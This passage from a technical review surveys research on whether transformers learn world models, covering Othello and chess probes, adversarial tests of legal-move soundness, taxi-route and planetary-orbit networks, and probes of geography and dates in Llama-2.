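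Editing also became simpler because each label corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding the right direction, which left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per position.

However, the network's internal representation of the board doesn't account for all of its predictions. From about move 30, the network often ranks the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler computations late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the board representation still changed predictions as expected in late positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

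These findings came from one small network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the same collections of games. The models' illegal-move rates ranged from 34% to 77% after 2,000 games and from 8% to 17% after 2 million. With the full set of random games, every model's rate was below 0.1%, but error rates rose to between 3% and 6% when the models had to generate two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the results worse.

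Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how the squares relate to one another. They looked for a linear map that would align the final-layer activity of two models, in some trials without any information about which points should match. The agreement reached 99% in some cases, and they consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the probes. But a network computes its predictions directly from its final layer, so two networks that predict the same legal moves will tend to have similar activity there, whether or not they represent a board.

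Yuan and Søgaard also present their result as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's octopus argument about meaning. However, they tested whether the models recover the board's structure, meaning the pattern of relations between squares (the layout up to isomorphism). The octopus argument is about reference, or how words connect to things in the world.

### One algorithm or many local rules

These experiments do not establish how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. In 2024 a researcher who posts as jylin04 and several colleagues published an interim report on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found rules in the model that each cover a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's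 ownership, regardless of whose discs are on B4 and C4. The rule is therefore sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result.

The network seems to choose moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make a move legal. jylin04 and colleagues found 610 neurons that each respond almost exactly when the board contains a pattern from a particular group. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict which moves are legal because corners, for example, are rarely legal early in the game.

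Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rule-based neurons with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees closely predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that matched a particular pattern. On squares outside the centre, this reduced the corresponding move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe, but other mechanisms must contribute, because the move usually kept much of its probability.

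Local rules are compatible with a world model, because the rules that jylin04 and colleagues describe compute the state of the board. Commenters on the post doubted that the network could have learned a more orderly method. The obvious algorithm updates the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if it ran them in parallel. jylin04 and colleagues can't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

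The distinction matters mostly for reliability, because an exact algorithm is right in every position, while rules that usually work and correct one another can fail in unusual combinations. jylin04 and colleagues suggest that such failures could explain the illegal moves Othello-GPT still makes, although they had not yet examined those errors.

### A chessboard learned from human games

Random games are convenient but unlike most real data, which people produce for a purpose. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that earlier attempts to find and edit a representation of the board worked poorly in the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the set of human games was too small. He trained chess networks with 25 million and 50 million parameters on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online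 chess site. The networks processed the games as plain text, one character at a time.

The larger network's chess moves were legal 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying games from memory. A linear probe that chose between 13 options for each square (six kinds of piece in two colours, or empty) was right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% on an untrained network.

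In 5,000 positions, Karvonen also deleted the piece that the network was about to move from the board represented in the network's activity, without changing the list of moves in the input. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal with that piece gone from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before the edit, the illegal moves were mainly moves of that piece.

Part of this improvement requires only that the network stop moving the removed piece. But only 85.4% of the new moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were possible only because the piece was gone. A queen moving to the vacated square would be one example. The edit was imperfect because it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

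Karvonen's networks also represented the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. A probe of the larger network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding a direction associated with high skill to its activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish, a chess engine, from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. This may be because the random openings had led the network to predict the moves of weak players.

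### An opponent that looks for errors

A model that nearly always makes legal moves in ordinary games may still make illegal ones in unusual positions. Balogh and Jelasity therefore tested soundness with an opponent that plays only legal moves but can choose them to provoke an illegal reply. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six game collections and four training objectives. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess.

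The four objectives were:

- Predicting the next token.
- Predicting all legal continuations with equal probability, so that the network learns to separate illegal moves from merely bad ones.
- Predicting the next token while also training a linear probe to read the board.
- Predicting all legal continuations while also training such a probe.

The next-token network trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time on unseen games. Balogh and Jelasity then had it play Black from 1,000 openings of ten moves each, and counted a game as a failure if the network broke a rule at any point. The failure rate depended strongly on how White chose its moves:

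| White's choice among its legal moves | Games in which the network failed |
|---|---|
| The move that the network ranks highest | 17.2% |
| The move that the network ranks lowest | 51.6% |
| The move that makes the probe's board least accurate | 54.1% |
| A random move | 67.3% |
| The move after which an illegal reply is most probable | 97.2% |

The failure rates look high next to 99.86% partly because a single illegal move is enough to fail. If every reply had an independent 0.14% chance of being illegal, about 7% of games with 50 replies would contain an illegal one. The actual failure rates are higher than that, which shows that errors are much more common in some positions than in others, and that a search can find those positions.

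Against the strongest opponent, these failures included illegal moves in 44.5% of games and wrong predictions that the game was over in 50.2%. (The two figures add up to slightly less than the total.) Wrongly predicting the end of a game is a different error from moving a piece illegally, but it is still an error about the position, since the rules determine when a game is over.

None of the 24 networks was sound, and Balogh and Jelasity got similar results from another 24 networks based on LLaMA, a newer design. More training data consistently helped. The next-token network trained on Lichess games looked the most robust, with a failure rate below 40% against the strongest opponent. However, its failure rate rose to 86.4% when games began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed sound because it predicts good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions.

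Many networks, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't rely only on a representation of the board, since the legal moves in a position hardly depend on how long the game has lasted. The cause may be simpler. In GPT-2's design, a network learns separate numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusted the numbers for places beyond the maximum length.

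The illegal moves don't always indicate that the network misrepresents the board. Attempts to move a piece that was blocked or had to stay put because of a check were among the most common. A network could make these mistakes because it misrepresents the position or because it hasn't fully learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity regard only attempts to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece as clear evidence that the network has the board wrong.

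### What a successful probe shows

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that, in most of their networks, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in the predictions. White succeeded in making the probe's board inaccurate, but this was a poor way to provoke illegal moves. In the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4% of the illegal moves provoked this way would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board, so errors in that board can't explain most of them.

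Training the probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the failure rate against the strongest opponent stayed nearly the same, at 97.6%. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change in the network's activity that would most improve the probe's reading of the board with the change that would most improve the move prediction. The two changes were almost perpendicular, which suggests that the probe and the prediction rely on different parts of the activity.

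This seems to contradict Karvonen's result, but the evidence is less direct. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the network's internal board and check whether its moves changed. They also placed their probes at the last layer, where the network has little left to compute except the output probabilities. Karvonen's probes were most accurate earlier, at layer 6 of 8 and around layer 12 of 16. Both results may be right, because a network could use a board in its middle layers and still carry an unused copy to the end. Either way, a network can break the rules often even when a probe reads the board from it almost perfectly.

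A successful probe shows that the board can be read from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network contains a linearly readable board, but that only deeper networks use it to make predictions. A probe can also fail when the information is present, as happened when researchers probed for colours instead of "mine" and "yours".

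Accuracy figures also depend on which squares researchers count. Chessboards have many empty squares, especially late in the game, and these are easy to classify. The accuracy of Balogh and Jelasity's probe falls from 95.5% to 88.1% if one counts only squares that contain a piece or that the probe wrongly labels as containing one.

Another weakness of probes as a test of a network's accuracy is that researchers train them to output the true board, which may differ from what the network's predictions depend on. In the networks trained jointly on next-token prediction and board reading, the probe's board agreed almost perfectly with the real one, but the moves to which the networks gave high probability matched the legal moves much less well. Balogh and Jelasity suggest developing probes that recover the position a network relies on, including any errors in it, but leave their design to future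 work.

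## Experiments with models trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

The chess experiments showed that a network can make legal moves nearly all the time and still fail when an opponent looks for its errors. Researchers have also studied transformers in two domains outside board games whose rules are fully known, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets. The transformers predict the next turn or orbital position almost perfectly, but researchers disagree about whether the models have learned the street map or the physics.

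### Why legal moves prove little

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that a network can be nearly always right about the next move yet have recovered almost none of a domain's rules, even though exact prediction of the legal next moves would recover them completely.

Their example is a simplified Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, it can have 1,001 heights, and only one of them is full. All seven moves are therefore legal in about 99.3% of positions (1,000/1,001 to the seventh power), so the model proposes a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about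 the board.

It scores so well because differences between positions can take many moves to affect which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues base their own tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about finite automata which implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The "interior" of a pair of states contains the sequences that are legal from both. The "boundary" contains the sequences that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at the last move.

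On the walker's line of five positions, the single move R belongs to the interior of positions 2 and 4. The sequence R, R belongs to their boundary, because a walker who starts at 4 can't take the second step. Other pairs of states can take more moves to distinguish. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves, and the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves. A test of single moves can't distinguish such boards.

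### Compression and distinction

The new tests compare a model's boundaries with the true ones. Let L_W(q) be the set of sequences that are legal from state q. Let L_m(s) be the set of sequences that the model accepts after a history s, which means that it gives every token in them a probability above a threshold (0.01 in the main experiments). Two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to states q₁ and q₂. B_W is the true boundary between these states, and B_m is the model's boundary, the shortest sequences that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

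recall = |B_W ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_m ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m|,

where the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences between the states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A coherent model would pass both the distinction test and the compression test. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and measures both precision and recall. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so there are no real differences to detect and recall is undefined. Its precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it doesn't.

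Compression is a strict test. Vafa and colleagues can't check every continuation, so they sample 30 from the model after one history. The pair of histories fails if the model rejects any of them after the other history. A model that mismatched just 2.3% of continuations at random would fail on half of all pairs. A low compression score therefore proves that a model is inconsistent, but not that it is inconsistent most of the time.

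### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that give directions. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as N, NW and E, so the network never receives the map.

They built three training sets. One contains 2.9 million shortest routes. Another contains 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which they varied the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks. They analysed a network of 89 million parameters for the first set and networks of 1.5 billion for the other two. The results were:

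| Training routes | Top-ranked turn is legal | Probe reads the current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks give valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. When the origin and destination never appeared together in training, 97% of the first network's routes are the shortest possible. Yet the two networks trained on shortest routes fail both new tests. The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. It would score 100% on compression if the test covered only the next turn.

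The random-walk data set is both the largest and the most varied, so its size or its variety could explain why the network trained on it scored better. But the noisy data set is ten times the size of the shortest-route set, and the network trained on it has 17 times as many parameters. That network scored almost no better on the new tests than the shortest-route one, so variety probably matters more than size here.

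Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions imply. They had each network generate 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections and fed the rides to a program that keeps every intersection in its real place. The program uses real streets while a ride is legal. At an illegal turn, it adds an invented street to whichever nearby intersection lets the ride continue longest. The random-walk network's map contains streets that supposedly lead northwest but run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

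Even if the network had a perfect map, a few wrong turns might make the map reconstructed from its routes just as inaccurate. To check this, Vafa and colleagues changed random turns in correct routes, introducing errors as often as the network made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. But this comparison assumes that errors are isolated. A driver with a good map who is mistaken about where she is may make several turns that would be right somewhere else, and the reconstruction program would add nonexistent streets to fit them.

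### Detours

The flaws have practical effects. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a closed road, and always left a route to the destination. In a harsher version, they substituted the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The share of valid rides fell as follows:

| Network and type of detour | No turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
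|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, random turn | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest routes, random turn | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random turn | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks, lowest-ranked turn | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

When 1% of turns were changed, almost a third of the shortest-route network's rides failed. Its training sequences average about 40 tokens, so about a third of rides should have included a detour, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. This network was trained only on shortest routes. The random-walk network, whose training data included wandering taxis, handled far more detours than any real driver would meet.

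Researchers have since tested other training methods on the taxi routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that networks trained to predict several future tokens at once compress better on the shortest-route data, and that a further change to training makes them more robust to detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wider ones, because depth helps transformers keep track of state.

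### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a parallel to the random-walk result in the two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. Without interference, both networks always played legal games. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

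Championship Othello games leave out most legal positions because good players avoid them. The random set was also more than 100 times larger, so the Othello results alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. Still, most text is more like championship games than random ones, which is a reason not to assume that a language model represents the world as coherently as the best models trained on random data.

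Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model judges new statements the same way after two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. (The paper's text puts every model's score below 0.40, which contradicts its table.) All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

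### A good map and a lost driver

The random-walk network may have a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked for directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to intersections. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. This is expected, because the original probe could already detect the taxi's location.

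Beckmann and colleagues' interventions are more informative. They edited the taxi's encoded position to put it next to the destination, then checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though a single success is a lenient standard. To look for streets, they inserted the direction representing one intersection, fed the network a turn, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network therefore seems to contain most of the street map and to use the taxi's position on it.

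The network also represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination. Without this representation, it still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so its knowledge of the streets is evidently separate from its ability to find a route.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to a weak signal for the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make a wrong one more active. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in rides between random pairs of intersections. Removing the noise cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending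 on the type of failure.

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so confusing two of them often does no harm. The network can then recover its position from its record of recent positions. This may be why it makes so few illegal turns even though it loses its place more often.

The compression failures have a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that lead to the same intersection. The network had the location right after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, during the continuations. With longer continuations, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the network still almost always had the starting location right.

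This changes the explanation for the random-walk network's inconsistent behaviour. The network is still incoherent by the behavioural definition, because it treats two histories that lead to the same state differently. However, its main fault is that it loses track of its position, and a weak position signal should be easier to repair than a wrong map. The analysis covers only the random-walk network, which was already the best of the three. The networks trained on shortest routes failed to distinguish most states and may well have much poorer maps.

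### Predicting orbits

Unlike a street map, a planet's orbit has both a geometric description and a physical explanation. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also applied to other problems. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns Newton's laws.

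They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which together span 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Each bin was treated as a token, so a model could predict positions the way it predicts words. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens.

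The predictions of the model trained on planetary orbits have an R² above 0.9999, so they account for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error is about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues used the inductive bias probe, which they also applied to the walker on a line, to find out what else the network had learned. The inferences a learner draws from a small data set depend on its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should therefore extrapolate from the state of a solar system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of its bodies.

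The walker is either in the same position or a different one, but two solar systems can be more or less similar. The general form of the probe therefore measures degrees of similarity. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of a different simple function of the state, and trained a fresh copy of the network further on each. This step is known as fine-tuning. If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D, then

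Î(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

measures how similarly the copies treat two inputs x and x′. E_D is the average over the data sets, and a value near zero means that the copies make nearly the same predictions for both inputs. Vafa and colleagues calculated the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. If the network extrapolated from the state, its values would match the oracle's, and a plot of one against the other would follow the diagonal. It didn't. The network often treated two orbits alike when their states were far apart, and differently when their states were close.

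### Five false laws of gravity

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network was trained on the orbits of our solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor in both size and direction.

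They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on others. To summarise its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions and got five formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
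| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The search found Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five samples, so the data and the search method were good enough to find it. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it an easier version of the test, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

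They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network doesn't follow Newton's law. All five formulas describe samples from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for short formulas returns one even when none fits well. An expression like cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1. The five formulas may be poor summaries of one irregular set of predictions.

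Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas were again wrong, though simpler. However, the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they may have learned it but failed to apply it here, and the test can't distinguish that from a lack of knowledge.

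### Just enough of the board

If the networks don't extrapolate from the true state, they may use something simpler. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of this in Othello. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so a network that predicts legal moves doesn't need to distinguish them. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves unchanged.

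They confirmed this with the inductive bias probe by separating pairs of different boards with the same legal moves from pairs with different legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. The other four types of network showed the same pattern in Othello and on the walker's line. The taxi network similarly groups intersections with the same legal turns.

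However, the probe seems to miss some of what these networks learn. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The answer depends on the whole board, so the earlier training must have left useful information about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise a different result from the same experiment, that types of network with better probe scores also tend to adapt better.

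### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the orbit network failed to learn Newton's mechanics. They argue that one cause is the division of space into 7,000 bins. Each bin is represented by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000, for example, is next to bin 3,001.

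The network only partly learned the bins' positions. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the bins' learned numbers that matched their true positions, and the best fit had an R² of about 0.86. At that level, the network represents a planet's location roughly but small distances poorly, and a circular orbit comes out as four blurred clouds. This is a serious handicap in modeling gravity, which depends on distance.

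Experiments with simple waves showed how the problem depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins cuts the error in the map by about 60%. Doubling the number requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The formula comes from small networks, and the benefit of adding data levels off for large data sets.

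The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because, with continuous coordinates, small errors build up from step to step until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

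Even then, the network didn't learn Newton's mechanics when it could see 100 past positions. Linear probes read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9), and Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model. When they limited the network to the last two positions, it learned what they call a Newtonian model, and the probes read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

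### Does the fix assume the answer?

This reply explains the original result more than it refutes it. It shows that a transformer can represent gravitational force, so the failure isn't a general limit of transformers. But it also supports the main claim of Vafa and colleagues, since even a network with an accurate representation of space predicted orbits well without representing force precisely.

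The first two changes assume very little about physics. Continuous coordinates only build in the assumption that nearby numbers represent nearby places, and the noise only makes the network more stable. But Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the current position and the one before. A researcher who didn't know this would have had no reason to choose that limit, and would have had a reason to avoid it, because the networks that saw more positions predicted better.

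The limit also nearly forces the network to compute the force. If r is the planet's position, Δt the time between observations and a its acceleration, then for short intervals

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) + a × (Δt)².

A network given only the last two positions has everything on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration, a, which is proportional to force. In this experiment the star's pull was the same in every system, so a depended only on the planet's position. In the original data the stars had different masses, so two positions would not have been enough to work out the pull.

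The Keplerian model also represents the world. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its elliptical orbit and its place and direction on that orbit, and vice versa, so both descriptions contain the same state. The Newtonian model is better for questions about new situations, such as a second star passing nearby. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that has learned the Newtonian mechanism could handle such cases, but they describe this as speculation.

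### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network's knowledge by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and may erase the knowledge that researchers want to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network's activity without changing its weights. In 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe of the raw coordinates and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not its representation of mass.

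Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, because every example in their copy of the fine-tuning set had a star of the same mass. This criticism is fair for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but less convincing for the five false laws, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have known more than it did. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. A probe got no useful information about the explosion's energy from a frozen network, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% because the network learned the answer during the test. The result of an inductive bias probe therefore depends on both what the network already knew and how fine-tuning changed it, and these are hard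 to separate.

The frozen probe doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law either. Its readings were off by about 25% on average, and symbolic regression found a 1/r² term only alongside another term that doesn't belong in the law. A probe alone also can't show that the network uses this information. The probe's result is compatible with the poor spatial map that Liu and colleagues found, because they examined the numbers that the network assigns to each bin before any processing, and later layers can combine many past positions into a better estimate.

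Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but also trained a similar network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts of orbits improved, even though it no longer output angular momentum when it made them. So bins don't prevent a network from benefiting from physics. But across their experiments, which also included videos of pendulums and springs, better readings of a physical quantity didn't always lead to better long forecasts.

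## Measurements inside language models trained on ordinary text

The taxi and orbit networks each learned a single domain, and researchers could compute the right answer for every input. A language model trained on ordinary text learns from descriptions of many more subjects, and no program can compute the full state of everything that text describes. Researchers therefore pick properties they can check, such as where a city lies or where a character left a key, and look for them inside the model one at a time.

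### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of open language models from 2023, and recorded the network's activity at the last token of each name. A linear probe then predicted latitude and longitude from that activity. Other probes predicted positions within the United States and New York City, and three kinds of dates. On names that the probes had not seen, they explained the following share of the variation (R²):

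| What the probe predicts | Smallest model (7 billion parameters) | Largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More complex probes did little better. Prompting the model for the location also made hardly any difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the results noticeably worse.

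A high R² can be misleading here. If the model has only a separate signal for each country, a probe could learn from its training examples which latitude goes with each signal and then put every city in the middle of its country. The resulting map would look good, even though the locations came from the probe's training examples rather than from the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves and retrained the probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out of the probe's training data. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right but its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak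 evidence for a learned map, because a hierarchy of regional signals could produce the same result.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports single neurons whose activity follows location or date, and takes these as strong evidence that the model uses the information. The paper only conjectures that the model's internal map and timeline belong to a larger causal model that the network uses for prediction.

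### What fixed word vectors already contain

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same test with static word vectors instead of a language model. Each word's vector is one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. No network processes the name, so these vectors can contain only associations between words.

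They still recovered about half the variation in coordinates and in years of death. Part of their disadvantage is that an average of words doesn't identify a particular place or person. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. On the places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
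|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia, an open research model, on R² for places, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz specified which entity each name refers to, while a language model has to infer it.

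His stronger argument is that a predictor can reach a high R² by knowing only which country each place is in. One that always answers with that country's average position reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which beats Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with the true positions at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, no method put historical figures in a meaningful order. The probes therefore mostly sort places by country and historical figures by century, which word associations could support. For example, places farther east have names whose vectors lie closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

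But another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2 contains more detail than an ordinary probe recovers. He removed the part of the model's activity that a country label could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's within-country correlations were higher, at 0.55 and 0.53. Getting the country right can reduce an ordinary probe's total error the most, so the probe may miss finer differences. Static vectors also contain some of this finer detail, but the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after their contribution was removed.

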